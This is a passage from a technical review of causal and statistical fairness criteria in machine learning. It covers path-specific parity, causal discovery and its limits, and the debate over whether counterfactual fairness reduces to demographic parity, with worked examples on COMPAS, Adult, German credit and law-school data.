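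The reverse inference, from a statistical criterion to counterfactual fairness, relies heavily on faithfulness. A firm that hires qualified men and randomly chosen women at the same rate satisfies demographic parity, but many of those men would have had a worse chance as women. Faithfulness rules out this case by assumption. Anthis and Veitch hope that people can use existing tools for group criteria to achieve counterfactual fairness. But a tool that adjusts decisions until the groups' rates match may make individual effects cancel out in this way, so matching rates alone are weak evidence of counterfactual fairness.

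Real data may also contain several biases at once. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) points out that S almost always influences who is in a dataset. If COMPAS has both label errors and selection on features that affect arrest, the path between V and S is open and S also influences D directly. A counterfactually fair model would then generally fail all three criteria.

### Accuracy on unbiased data

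Anthis and Veitch also prove that under selection on the features, the most accurate counterfactually fair model is also the most accurate of all models for a population without selection. The chance of D = 1 given V is the same inside and outside the dataset, so the model learns the right relationship between V and D.

Under selection on the label, this also requires the overall share with D = 1 to be the same in the dataset and the population. In the medical example, if there are equal numbers of rich and poor people, half the population is ill, but two-thirds of the tested people are. A model trained on data from the tested people would estimate an 89% risk for someone with the symptom, when the true risk is 80%.

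This guarantee does not cover errors in the label, because the model learns to predict the recorded label. Anthis and Veitch's method makes a prediction for each person under both values of S and averages the two, weighted by the size of each group. In the synthetic data, the model gives a person with a degree a 66% chance of a recorded yes as a woman and an 80% chance as a man. With groups of equal size, everyone with a degree gets a prediction of 73%, although 80% of them deserve a yes.

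Anthis and Veitch tested the method on the Adult census data, with a simulated sensitive attribute and each bias added in turn. With errors in the label, the method was less accurate than an ordinary model on the biased data (77.0% against 82.8%) but more accurate on unbiased data (82.0% against 80.3%). With selection on the label, it was 86.6% accurate on unbiased data, against 85.7% for the ordinary model, and with selection on the features both reached 87.0%. The criterion that theory predicted held to within half a percentage point each time, while the other criteria were off by 8 to 82 points. Because they built the biases into the data themselves, the test checks their mathematics but doesn't show which bias a real dataset has.

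### A different kind of parity on each path

Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, address the case where some paths are fair and others are not. An influence that is not justified as a business necessity must have no effect on R, which they call *causal statistical parity*. An influence that is justified in this way must have the same effect on R as on D, which they call *causal predictive parity*.

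Earlier path-specific methods restrict only the unfair paths. In the construction example, the path through the strength test alone lowers women's ratings by 5 points. If this path is fair and all the others are unfair, these methods would allow a model that removes every unfair effect but doubles the weight of the test, so that women lose 10 points instead of 5, while causal predictive parity forbids it.

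The link with calibration is easiest to see in a linear model. Let M = aS + U_M and D = bS + cM + U_D, with independent background variables that average zero. The best predictor is

R = bS + cM = (b + ac)S + cU_M.

Moving S from 0 to 1 changes both D and R by b + ac. If two people have the same R but different S, the person with S = 1 must have a cU_M that is lower by b + ac, which offsets the effect of S. Both therefore have the same expected D, as calibration in this average sense requires.

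Plečko and Bareinboim test the direct, indirect and spurious parts of a gap. If no part is a business necessity, all three must be zero, and demographic parity follows. If every part is a business necessity, they expect calibration, but this depends on having a good predictor, because their test compares only average effects. Suppose recruiters said yes to 60% of men and 40% of women, and the whole gap came from the direct path. A lottery that picked 60% of men and 40% of women would have the same direct effect as the recruiters' decisions. But 60% of the men it picked would have D = 1, compared with 40% of the women, so it would pass the test without being calibrated.

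For COMPAS, they imagine a court that allows differences due to age and sex, which belong to the spurious part of the racial gap. The court allows no direct effect of race and no indirect effect through juvenile offences, prior offences or the current charge. The table gives each part of the gap between non-white and white defendants in percentage points, with 95% margins of error:

| | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
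|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded reoffending | −0.1 ± 2.6 | 5.1 ± 1.2 | 3.2 ± 1.5 |
| COMPAS predictions | 6.0 ± 3.0 | 7.7 ± 1.5 | 3.8 ± 1.6 |
| Adjusted predictions | −0.7 ± 1.1 | 0.3 ± 2.0 | 2.8 ± 1.2 |

COMPAS fails the tests for direct and indirect effects, while a model trained on adjusted data passes. Both pass the test for the spurious effect, which requires the effect on the predictions to match the effect on the record. COMPAS would probably have failed even if the court had allowed every path, because its direct and indirect effects are larger than those in the record. Applying a threshold to scores can widen a gap, which may account for some of the excess.

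Chiappa and Isaac draw an arrow from race to recorded reoffending, but the direct effect in the record is about zero. This doesn't refute them, because the margin of error allows an effect of a few points and uneven policing could also act through prior arrests. It does make the choice of allowed paths important. If the court allowed the path through prior arrests, causal predictive parity would require the model to reproduce that path's effect, including any part that came from uneven policing.

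Plečko and Bareinboim also trained models under different choices of business necessity. Allowing neither the indirect nor the spurious part gave the smallest racial gap and the worst calibration, while allowing both gave the largest gap and the best calibration. In this sense, demographic parity and calibration are two ends of a range. People still have to decide where in the range a model should be, but they can do so by arguing about which paths to allow.

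### When the two kinds of parity conflict

A model can't always meet both requirements. In *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning*, Edström, Barros and colleagues (2026) work out when it can if the sensitive attribute S is continuous, such as age. They use slopes with respect to S instead of comparing two values of S. The slope of R must be zero on an unfair path and must match the slope of the expected D on a fair path.

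Suppose the arrow S → D is unfair and the arrow M → D is fair. A model can satisfy both requirements exactly when the influence of M on D doesn't depend on S:

∂²E[D | S, M] / ∂S ∂M = 0.

If this holds, the expected decision is a sum g(M) + h(S), and the model can keep g(M) and replace h(S) with a constant. For a yes-or-no attribute such as sex, differences replace slopes in the condition. If a year of experience adds 2 points to everyone's rating and women lose 3 points, a fair model keeps the 2-point gain and drops the 3-point penalty. But if a year adds 2 points for men and 1 for women, no model that ignores sex can match both gains.

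Removing S alone can also distort the fair paths. In one simulation, D equalled −S + Z + M plus noise, and Z and M were correlated with S. When Edström and colleagues penalised only the influence of S, the weights on Z and M fell from about 1 to about 0.5 because these variables were partly proxies for S. Adding a penalty for departing from the original weights reduced this distortion.

They then predicted recidivism from COMPAS data, forbidding direct effects of race, sex and age but allowing paths through prior offences and the charge. The version with the heavier penalty kept the influence of the allowed features closest to that in the unrestricted model, but left slightly more direct influence than the others. Its accuracy was similar to that of the other versions with fairness penalties.

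### Path-by-path tests for language models

Researchers have also begun to apply these distinctions to large language models. *PopResume* divides the indirect effect on a résumé score into a business-necessity path through education and experience and a redlining path through name and address. Features on one path may influence those on the other, so the size of each part can depend on which path's features are changed first. The method calculates the effects in both orders and averages them. Tests of eight models on résumés for five occupations found patterns of discrimination that the overall gaps didn't show. Unlike Plečko and Bareinboim's test, this division doesn't require the business-necessity effect to match a recorded outcome.

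*Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) applies the approach to generated text. For example, an analyst testing an employment service might want fictional job applicants whose sex has no direct effect on their employment or salary but still affects both through education. The method estimates the relationships in population data, removes the effects the analyst has ruled out and draws a profile from the adjusted distribution. A language model then turns the profile into a story.

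The experiments used four language models, three American surveys and one synthetic population. Removing all effects left gaps that were statistically indistinguishable from zero in all 20 comparisons. Allowing the path through education in the synthetic population left a salary gap, as intended. The language models only had to write up the adjusted facts they were given, so these results do not show that the models' own judgements had become fair. The method needs representative population data and a credible graph, and it can't keep the spurious influence of one background variable while removing that of another.

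### Structures and criteria

The table matches each structure with the test that suits it. Rows on selection take counterfactual fairness as the goal.

| Structure | Suitable test for R | What the match depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Every path from S to D is unfair | Demographic parity | No difference between the groups is legitimate |
| S → M → D, and the path is fair | Calibration | D is accurate, and R keeps what M reveals about D |
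| S → D → X, and the path is fair | Equalized odds | D is accurate, and S affects X only through D |
| Some paths are fair and others unfair | Zero effect on unfair paths, the same effect as on D on fair ones | The data identify the effects, and S doesn't change the influence of the fair features |
| D_f → D ← S, with D_f independent of S | Demographic parity | Equal shares of each group deserve a yes |
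| D_f → D ← S, with D_f dependent on S | Equalized odds or calibration, with D_f in place of D | Outside information about D_f |
| V → D → I ← S (selection on the label) | Equalized odds | Anthis and Veitch's three conditions |
| D ← V → I ← S (selection on the features) | Calibration | The same conditions, and R keeps what V reveals about D |
| Errors in the label and selection on the features together | None of the three | – |

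## Whether data can reveal the structure

An auditor has to know which causal structure produced the data before picking a suitable fairness criterion. Recorded data can rule out some structures, but several usually remain, and whether anyone discriminated can depend on which of them is correct.

### Graphs with the same independences

In the hiring example with religious belief, the graph was S ← E → D, and education (E) accounted for the whole 24-point gap. If belief instead influences how much education people get, one arrow reverses and the graph becomes S → E → D. The numbers stay the same, but being religious now lowers the chance of a job by 24 points.

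More data on these three variables would not help, because the two graphs are *Markov equivalent*, which means that d-separation gives both the same independences. Here the only one is between belief and hiring among people with the same education. The reversed chain S ← E ← D implies it too. Bonchi, Hajian and colleagues (2015), in *Exposing the Probabilistic Causal Structure of Discrimination*, point out that a Bayesian network therefore can't distinguish a chain from its reverse. The collider S → E ← D implies a different independence, between belief and hiring among all applicants.

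Two graphs are equivalent if they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two parents are not connected to each other. The graph with both a direct and an indirect path connects every pair among S, M and D, so none of its colliders count. All six ways of drawing its arrows without a cycle are therefore equivalent, and independence tests can't determine the direction of any arrow.

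### When effects cancel

Programs that learn graphs from data usually also assume faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data follows from the graph by d-separation. This assumption fails when effects cancel exactly.

Suppose 75% of the women and 50% of the men who apply to a firm have experience. The recruiters say yes to 80% of experienced men and 40% of other men, but only to 70% and 30% of the corresponding women. The overall rates are

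Men: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 60%

Women: 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 60%

Every woman faces a 10-point penalty, but sex and the decision are independent. The PC algorithm, a standard method for learning graphs, starts by connecting all the variables and then deletes the connection between any two it finds independent. It would delete the one between S and D at the first step, so it would never compare men and women with the same experience. It would then infer the collider S → M ← D, in which the firm's decision causes applicants' past experience. An analyst would notice that this is impossible, but could miss a similar mistake with less familiar variables.

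The college with two readers, one who admits only men and one who admits only women, is a worse case. Suppose the file records which reader handled each application, and half the applicants are women. Sex, reader and decision are then pairwise independent, so PC would delete all three connections, even though sex and reader together determine every decision.

Approximate cancellation is enough to mislead a test, which weakens the usual defence of faithfulness, that exact cancellation would be a remarkable coincidence. With 500 men and 500 women, a test at the usual 5% level would not reject independence for a gap of up to about 6 percentage points between their success rates. A firm may also produce cancellation deliberately, by adjusting its standards until equal shares of men and women succeed, so faithfulness is harder to defend here than in, say, genetics.

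### Two scenarios with the same joint distribution

Hardt and colleagues constructed two scenarios to find out how much an oblivious test can reveal. Both could describe a lender predicting who will repay. S and D each take the values −1 and 1. D = 1 means that the person repays, and each group contains half of all people.

In the first scenario, the graph is S → D → X₂. The chance of repayment depends on the group:

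P(D = 1 | S = s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2s)),

which is 88% for S = 1 and 12% for S = −1. X₂ is a record of financial activity, equal to D plus standard normal noise. By Bayes' theorem, a person's chance of repaying is then

P(D = 1 | S, X₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2(S + X₂))),

so the most accurate score is R = S + X₂. Two people with the same financial record get different scores because of their group. Hardt and colleagues compare this to profiling.

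In the second scenario, the graph is S → X₁ → D, where X₁ is wealth. Repayment depends only on wealth:

P(D = 1 | X₁) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2X₁)).

The most accurate score is now R = X₁, which many people would accept. In the group S = 1, wealth is a mixture of two normal distributions with variance one, with 88% of people in the one centred on 2 and 12% in the one centred on 0. In the group S = −1, the proportions are the same, but the larger component is centred on −2. These are exactly the distributions of S + X₂ in the first scenario.

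S, D and R therefore have the same joint distribution in both scenarios, so an oblivious test must give the same result for both. In each, R is calibrated but fails demographic parity and equalized odds. An applicant with S = 1 and a score of 1 has an 88% chance of repaying, and one with S = −1 and a score of −1 has a 12% chance. These two applicants have identical financial records in the first scenario, but one is richer in the second.

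Enforcing equalized odds also means something different in each scenario. In the first, the best score that satisfies it is X₂, so the lender stops using the group. In the second, the best score is X₁ − S, so the lender has to score a person with S = 1 two points lower than an equally wealthy person with S = −1.

Adding the features to the test doesn't help. A file could contain both wealth and financial activity, with X₁ = S + X₂ for everyone, and still fit either story:

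| | First scenario | Second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Causes of repayment | S → D | S → X₁ → D |
| Causes of the other feature | D → X₂, then S → X₁ ← X₂ | S → X₂ ← X₁ |
| Most accurate score | S + X₂ | X₁ |
| Most accurate score with equalized odds | X₂ | X₁ − S |

Hardt and colleagues see their criterion as a way to find concerns that need investigation. They conclude that passing or failing it doesn't prove a model fair or unfair.

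### The impossibility theorem

Kilbertus and colleagues turned this example into a theorem about unresolved discrimination, which is a directed path from S to R that passes through no resolving variable. They proved that no criterion computed from the joint distribution of S, D, the features and R can determine in general whether the most accurate model has such a path, even when everyone agrees on which variables are resolving.

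In the proof, wealth is a resolving variable. In the second scenario, the most accurate model uses only wealth, so the only path from S to R is S → X₁ → R, and there is no unresolved discrimination. In the first scenario, the most accurate model uses S and X₂. Its paths are S → R and S → D → X₂ → R, and neither contains wealth, so there is unresolved discrimination. The two scenarios have the same joint distribution, so a criterion based only on that distribution gives the same answer for both and must be wrong about one of them.

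In the first scenario, a lender could replace S + X₂ with wealth, because the two are always equal. Every applicant would get the same score, but the unresolved discrimination would be gone. Unresolved discrimination depends on how a model arrives at its output, which nobody can infer from the outputs alone.

The two graphs are not Markov equivalent, so the proof depends on a violation of faithfulness. Each graph fails to imply an independence that holds in the data. The first doesn't imply that repayment is independent of group among people with the same wealth, and the second doesn't imply that financial activity is independent of group among people with the same D. Someone who insisted on faithfulness would therefore reject both graphs. Kilbertus and colleagues reply that such violations arise naturally when people design models, and their own method for proxies works by exact cancellation.

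The conclusion also holds without this unusual example. Consider a model that bases hiring decisions (R) on education (E) alone, and suppose nobody has labelled education as resolving. If belief (S) influences education, the path S → E → R is unresolved discrimination. If education influences belief, there is no directed path from S to R. The two graphs are Markov equivalent, so even faithful data can't distinguish them.

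The theorem shows only that no criterion works for every dataset. A particular dataset may still reveal an arrow, sometimes through the instrumental-variable inequalities.

### Graphs learned from fairness datasets

In *Causal Discovery for Fairness* (2023), Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues compared PC with three other algorithms to test how much the choice matters. Like PC, FCI uses independence tests, but it allows for hidden common causes. GES looks for the graph that best balances fit and simplicity. SBCN, the method of Bonchi and colleagues, keeps an arrow only if the cause comes first and makes the effect more likely.

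The first test used 100,000 records from a known graph of six variables. The algorithms PC, FCI and GES all found the seven connections but left three without a direction. A larger sample would not have helped, because a graph with those arrows reversed could have produced the same distribution. Another algorithm, LiNGAM, can find directions when relationships are linear and the noise is not normally distributed. It failed on these data, which had normal noise, but recovered the whole graph when the noise was uniform.

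On real data the algorithms disagreed about the direct arrow itself. Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Humility*, later ran three of them on Adult with a larger set of variables, and PC and GES gave the opposite answer from before:

| Study | Arrow | PC | FCI | GES | SBCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binkytė and colleagues, COMPAS | Race → reoffending | Present | Present | Absent | Absent |
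| Binkytė and colleagues, Adult | Sex → income | Absent | Absent | Absent | Present |
| Zanna and colleagues, Adult | Sex → income | Present | Unresolved | Present | Not tested |

The measured discrimination also varied, with the total effect of being non-white on recorded reoffending in COMPAS ranging from 5.0 to 12.5 percentage points. Binkytė and colleagues also measured the indirect effect through age and sex, which they treated as unfair. In the PC graph, this effect was 9.6 points against non-white defendants if race influenced age, and 6.4 points in their favour if age influenced race.

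An arrow between race and age makes no sense in either direction, because neither changes the other. The two probably correlate because of who gets arrested and how the groups' age profiles differ. A double-headed arrow would represent this better. The estimate of 5.0 points came from a graph that treated both age and sex as common causes. That graph is closest to the approach of Plečko and Bareinboim, who place both among the features that S does not influence, and its estimate is more credible than the larger ones. On the Adult dataset, an equally implausible arrow between sex and age moved the indirect effect from about zero to 18 points.

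Causal discovery methods still disagree when they use language models. *Fairness-Driven LLM-based Causal Discovery with Active Learning and Dynamic Scoring* (2025) reports that asking a language model about each pair of variables in the Adult dataset gave 401 indirect paths from age, sex and race to salary, and a total effect of 0.39. A more selective method that also used a language model gave a total effect of 0.008.

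An expert's graph can provide a benchmark, though not always a good one. Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, asked a clinician to help draw a graph for 299 heart-failure patients. Four algorithms each found between 6 and 10 of its 27 connections. The direct effect of gender on death was −6.9 points with the expert's graph and +3.2 points with the graph from the FCI algorithm. This reversal is weak evidence of a real disagreement, because the standard deviation of the effect under the expert's graph was more than 39 points. The expert's graph also contained cycles, which the algorithms don't allow.

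### Auditing a model across many graphs

If the data can't single out one graph, an auditor can check a model against all the plausible ones, though there may be many. In *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026), the graph that GES learned from the Adult dataset had two connections without a direction, so it represented up to four graphs. With ten variables, there are about 4 × 10¹⁸ possible graphs.

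Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, proceed as follows:

1. Resample the data many times and run a discovery algorithm on each sample.
2. List every graph that is equivalent to one of the results.
3. Fit equations to each graph and use them to calculate what each person's features would have been with a different S.
4. Give these features to the model and count how many of its decisions change.

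On COMPAS, this produced 1,061 graphs. The team then required race, age and sex to come before all other variables, with no connections among the three, which left 352. Under those graphs, 28.8% of the white defendants whom one model predicted would not reoffend would have got the opposite prediction if they had been Black. Both ends of the 95% interval also rounded to 28.8%.

That precision is misleading because the interval covers only uncertainty about the graph, and the method assumes that there are no hidden common causes. Once race is placed first in the causal order, the method assumes that the spurious part of the gap is zero, so it counts any correlation between race and prior convictions as an effect of race, even if part of it comes from a family history that the data omit.

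A test on synthetic data shows how much such constraints matter. Among people in the disadvantaged group whom a logistic regression rejected, the share who would have been accepted in the other group averaged 21% with no constraints and ranged from 0 to 60%. Requiring S to come first raised the average to 58% and narrowed the range to 50–67%. Ruling out an arrow from S to one of the two features instead gave an average of 0.4% and a range of 0–7%. Someone who imposed that last constraint by mistake would be confident that the model was fair.

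Other methods use the set of graphs to train a model. *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (2022) presents a way to find features that S does not influence, so that predictions based on them are counterfactually fair. On synthetic data with ten variables, a model of this kind had an average unfairness of 0.08 when an algorithm learned the graph, compared with 0.20 for a model that left S out and 0 for a model that used the true graph.

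The method in *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (Chikahara, 2026) first groups features into clusters, such as all physical test scores, and learns only the arrows between clusters, which requires far fewer independence tests. It then finds the sets of variables that might be right to adjust for and penalises the model for the largest effect of S under any of them. This protects against choosing the wrong graph from the candidates, but the candidates still depend on faithfulness and the absence of hidden common causes.

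### Two models of German credit

In *Implementing Causal Perception*, Álvarez (2026) simulates two loan officers who assess the same 300 applicants from the German credit dataset using causal graphs that differ by one arrow. Both officers believe gender influences an applicant's finances, but only the first believes it also influences credit risk directly. Each officer fits equations to the same training data and approves everyone whose predicted chance of being a good risk is at least 0.70.

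The table gives the women's approval rate minus the men's, in percentage points:

| Comparison | With S → D | Without S → D |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men who applied | −59.4 | −17.0 |
| Everyone set to female or male, with other features generated anew | −45.0 | +9.7 |
| The same, but keeping each applicant's background variables | −15.0 | +3.7 |

In the last row, which uses the three steps of counterfactual fairness, one model disadvantages women and the other slightly favours them. The officers would disagree about 65 of the 300 applicants. Accuracy doesn't help to choose between the two, because the first ranks a good risk above a bad one 56.3% of the time and the second 55.5%.

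The models' predictions were close, differing by about 5 points with everyone set to female and by less than 3 with everyone set to male. But many predictions were near 70%, so small shifts moved a lot of people across the threshold.

These two models also differ from the scenarios of Hardt and colleagues in that more data could separate them. The second model is the first with one coefficient set to zero. Álvarez's figures imply that the estimated coefficient, 0.383, is about two standard errors from zero, which is weak evidence for the arrow. A much larger sample would show whether the coefficient is zero, though a hidden common cause of gender and credit risk could still produce a nonzero coefficient without a direct effect.

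### What could narrow the choice

Timing is the easiest extra information to obtain. An applicant's income can't influence the sex recorded at birth, so an analyst can rule out that arrow before looking at any data. One such fact may determine the direction of several arrows. In the six-variable graph of Binkytė and colleagues, knowing that one variable came before its neighbour would have fixed the direction of both the arrow between them and the next one.

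But timing can't rule out hidden common causes, and a record's date can differ from the date of what it measures. In the first of the two lending scenarios, the arrow D → X₂ seems to be excluded because repayment comes after the lender sees an applicant's financial activity. The same data would arise without that arrow, though, if a lasting trait such as reliability fully determined repayment and also shaped financial activity.

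An experiment could distinguish those scenarios. If the lender gave money to a random half of its borrowers, their repayment would rise in the second scenario, where wealth influences it, but not in the first. The firm whose effects cancelled could remove names and other signs of sex from a random half of its files. If recruiters then judged everyone in that half by the standard they had used for men, the share of women who got a yes would rise from 60% to 70%, revealing the penalty.

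Better measurement can help where more data of the same kind would not. At the college with two readers, an analyst cannot detect the influence of sex until the data include who read each application. In the German credit data, gender comes from a column that mixes sex with marital status, so even a correct arrow from gender would be hard to interpret. Inferring the hidden fair decision, D_f, also requires outside evidence, such as a sample of carefully checked labels.

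People who know the institution can often say who saw which information, and when. At Berkeley, they could say that individual departments made most of the decisions. For a company's own model, the code shows which inputs it uses, so the arrows into R are known, but how S influences those inputs is uncertain. Even partial knowledge can be useful. *Front-door Adjustment Beyond Markov Equivalence with Limited Graph Knowledge* (2023) presents a method that requires knowing only which variables S influences directly, which is easier to defend than a whole graph. However, the method also needs features that S influences only through other features, and the German credit data may not have any.

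Zanna and colleagues propose that auditors document all this in a "Causal Card". Auditors would list the graphs they considered, the assumptions that matter and the known omissions, and rate each claim as stable, sensitive to assumptions or unresolved. In their own card for Adult, Zanna and colleagues report that no path from a protected attribute to income was fully directed in all three graphs. They haven't yet tested whether such cards change decisions, and they warn that an organisation may play down uncertainty when it wants approval for a system and emphasise it when it wants to delay a remedy.

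## The dispute over causal and statistical definitions

Counterfactual fairness and the path-specific criteria require causal assumptions, and researchers disagree about whether those assumptions are worth making. If recorded data seldom determine the causal graph, criteria that don't need one, such as demographic parity, become more appealing.

### The case for causal definitions

Whether a gap is unfair and how to remedy it usually depend on how it arose. If recruiters at the hypothetical firm treated equally experienced men and women differently, retraining the recruiters could close the gap. If the gap arose because fewer of the women had experience, retraining wouldn't close it, and the firm might offer traineeships instead. Statistical criteria alone can't distinguish these cases.

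Causal definitions are also closer to the legal question. Title VII, the main American law against employment discrimination, forbids employers from treating someone worse "because of" race or sex. According to *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025), this test includes *but-for* causation, which holds when the outcome would not have happened without the supposed cause. A difference between group rates can be evidence of but-for causation but is not the same thing. At the college with two readers, for example, the rates are equal even though sex determines the outcome of every application.

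However, causal definitions can disagree with one another. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, discusses an example from Plečko and Bareinboim in which S is gender, X is an employee's performance and D is the salary:

X = −S + U_X

D = S + X + U_D

Changing S from 0 to 1 lowers performance by 1, which lowers pay by 1, but it also raises pay directly by 1. The total effect is zero, so the salary passes a test of counterfactual fairness even though the employer pays a bonus for gender. Silva, who helped create the criterion, replies that its purpose is to choose information for a prediction, not to judge pay an employer has already set. An auditor of existing salaries would need a path-specific criterion.

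### The case for statistical definitions

A larger sample reduces the uncertainty in a statistical criterion. If a model recommends 60% of 1,000 men and 40% of 1,000 women, the gap is 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4 points. With 100,000 of each, the margin is about 0.4 points. If the uncertainty in a causal estimate comes from doubt about the graph, more records of the same kind can't reduce it.

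An organisation can also use the assumptions to excuse itself, for example by omitting an arrow from the graph or declaring a convenient feature legitimate. Some of the assumptions cannot be tested. Silva cites the statistician Philip Dawid, who calls counterfactual assumptions metaphysical because no experiment could refute some of their implications, but Silva and Dawid both accept that counterfactual models have legitimate uses.

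Defenders of causal definitions can reply that modest assumptions are often enough. As *FairPFN* (2025) points out, counterfactual fairness originally required a full causal model, while Plečko and Bareinboim's standard fairness model only requires the user to sort the variables into sets. But people can disagree about which set a variable belongs in, as they do about zip code.

Statistical audits can also be unreliable when groups are small. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, criticises comparing a single number with a fixed threshold, as in the four-fifths rule, which flags a group whose selection rate is less than 80% of another group's. If two groups of 25 people both have a true selection rate of 50%, the rule will flag one of them by chance about 40% of the time. Ferrara recommends hypothesis tests that account for group size.

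### Is counterfactual fairness just demographic parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the two criteria are basically equivalent. If they were right, an auditor could check counterfactual fairness by comparing the groups' outputs, without a causal graph.

One direction of the equivalence holds if S is independent of everything else that affects the output, including hidden traits and any inputs that S does not influence. With R(1) for the output a person would get if S were 1, a counterfactually fair model then satisfies

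P(R = r | S = 0) = P(R(1) = r | S = 0) = P(R(1) = r | S = 1) = P(R = r | S = 1).

The first equality is counterfactual fairness averaged over everyone with S = 0. The second follows from the independence assumption. The third holds because R(1) is the actual output for people with S = 1. Counterfactual fairness therefore implies demographic parity.

This implication fails without the independence assumption. For example, if zip code and race share a cause but race doesn't affect zip code, a lender that uses only zip code can approve racial groups at different rates even though race has no effect on its decisions. How people are selected into the data can also violate the assumption. Path-specific criteria don't imply parity either, because the paths they allow can produce a gap between groups.

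For the other direction, Rosenblatt and Witter start with any predictor that satisfies demographic parity. They treat its output as the hidden trait U and define a new predictor that returns U. Changing S does not change U, so they conclude that the new predictor is counterfactually fair. Silva objects that calling a number U doesn't make it a real cause of anyone's features. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that they choose the causal model themselves. At most, their proof shows that the predictor would be fair under some causal model that fits the data, and that model may be false.

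In an invented example, a college has 400 places and 800 applicants. There are 100 white applicants at each of the scores 50, 60, 70 and 80, and 100 Black applicants at each of the scores 30, 40, 50 and 60. The college admits the top half of each group, which satisfies demographic parity.

If being Black lowers everyone's score by exactly 20 points, this rule is also counterfactually fair. A white applicant with 70 would have scored 50 as a Black applicant and would still have got in. But a person's score as a white applicant might instead be unrelated to their score as a Black applicant. The white applicant with 70 would then have been equally likely to score 30, 40, 50 or 60 as a Black applicant. Half of all applicants would have received the opposite decision, even though the college's files would look the same in both cases.

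Silva's counterexample uses normal distributions. Write X₀ and X₁ for the scores a person would have with S = 0 and S = 1, and ρ for the correlation between them. The model measures how many standard deviations an applicant is above the group's average:

R = (X − μ_S) / σ_S.

R has the same distribution in both groups, so demographic parity holds. If someone with S = 0 and R = r had instead had S = 1, their output would have had a mean of ρr and a variance of 1 − ρ². Counterfactual fairness requires that output to be exactly r, which happens only if ρ = 1.

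Nobody has both scores, so the data determine the averages and variances but not ρ. Even an experiment that assigned S at random would not reveal it. If the college admits the top half of each group, the share of applicants whose decision would change is

1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π,

which is zero for ρ = 1, 14% for ρ = 0.9 and 33% for ρ = 0.5. Silva favours calculating ranges in such cases, as Rho and colleagues do. Here the range is 0 to 100% if ρ could be anything, and 0 to 50% if it is not negative.

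Demographic parity therefore implies counterfactual fairness only under strong causal assumptions. Changing S must not change a person's rank within their group, a condition that holds under an equation like X = aS + U. The model must also treat people of the same rank in different groups alike. If the college admitted the top half of the white applicants and the bottom half of the Black applicants, it would satisfy demographic parity, but changing applicants' race while keeping their rank the same would reverse every decision.

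### The law-school benchmarks

Rosenblatt and Witter also used the law-school data to compare two simple methods with algorithms based on Kusner's three levels. The simple methods start with ordinary predictions of first-year grades. One standardises each prediction within the student's group, much as in Silva's counterexample, and the other uses the student's rank within the group. Both then convert the result to the scale of the whole population.

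The last column below gives the probability of differences at least this large among four groups, defined by race and sex, if all four had the same distribution of predictions:

| Method | Prediction error | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| "Level 1" | 0.933 | 10⁻⁴⁷ |
| Level 2 | 0.936 | 0.95 |
| Level 3 | 0.908 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Standardised within groups | 0.919 | 0.98 |
| Ranked within groups | 0.921 | 0.998 |
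| All inputs, no fairness constraint | 0.881 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷⁹ |

They report that both simple methods beat all three causal algorithms. But Level 3 has a lower error than either simple method, although it fails the parity test. Their "Level 1" leaves out race and sex but keeps grades and test scores, which S influences, so it isn't the method that Kusner and colleagues proposed. The simple methods do clearly beat Level 2, because they are more accurate and satisfy parity at least as well.

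Level 3 fails because its equations don't fit the data on these students. The equations imply that the residuals have the same distribution in every group, and the tests reject this for both undergraduate grades and entrance-exam scores. Silva argues that results from a wrong causal model can't count against the definition. That is fair, but anyone who applies the definition needs a causal model, and an ordinary statistical test detected the error in this one.

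The two sides also disagree about whether to preserve the order of students within a group. The simple methods keep the order of the original predictions, while the causal algorithms changed it in a sample of 40 Black men. Rosenblatt and Witter consider a stable order more trustworthy. Silva replies that there is little reason to preserve a ranking that is mostly noise, since first-year grades are hard to predict from these data and even an ordinary regression ranks students very differently from their actual grades.

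### Are causally fair policies worse on every goal?

A more damaging objection comes from Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*. They consider a college that wants more graduates and more students from an underrepresented group. People may disagree about how much diversity is worth, so the value of admitting an applicant is

chance of graduating + λ (if the applicant belongs to the group),

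where λ can be zero or any positive number. A policy is *strongly Pareto dominated* if some other policy that fits the available places is better for every λ.

Suppose that in the example with 800 applicants, each person's score is also the percentage chance of graduating if admitted:

| Rule | Black students admitted | Expected graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Highest scores overall | 100 | 270 |
| Top half of each group | 200 | 260 |
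| Top 100 white and top 300 Black applicants | 300 | 230 |
| Lottery | 200 | 220 |

The third rule strongly dominates the lottery because it results in more graduates and more Black students. None of the first three rules dominates another.

Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated 100,000 applicants for 50,000 places. A third of the applicants belonged to a group with fewer educational opportunities, which lowered both their preparation and their test scores. Their equations imply that 50% of this group and 67.5% of the others would graduate if admitted. For each causal definition they tested, they calculated the best policy that satisfied it, and all of these policies were strongly dominated. The best policy under counterfactual fairness was a lottery.

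The argument starts with the applicant who has the highest chance of admission. If this person had been of the other race, any score would have been possible. Counterfactual fairness requires the average chance of admission over all those scores to equal the person's actual chance. Since no applicant has a higher chance, the average can equal it only if every applicant of the other race has that same chance. The same argument, starting from an applicant of the other race, shows that everyone else has this chance too. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and race did not influence age, the college could favour some ages but still could not use the scores.

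This is a strict reading of counterfactual fairness, applied to a rule that uses only race and the score because the college sees nothing else. Kusner and colleagues' theorem is about functions of the hidden trait, which no college can observe directly.

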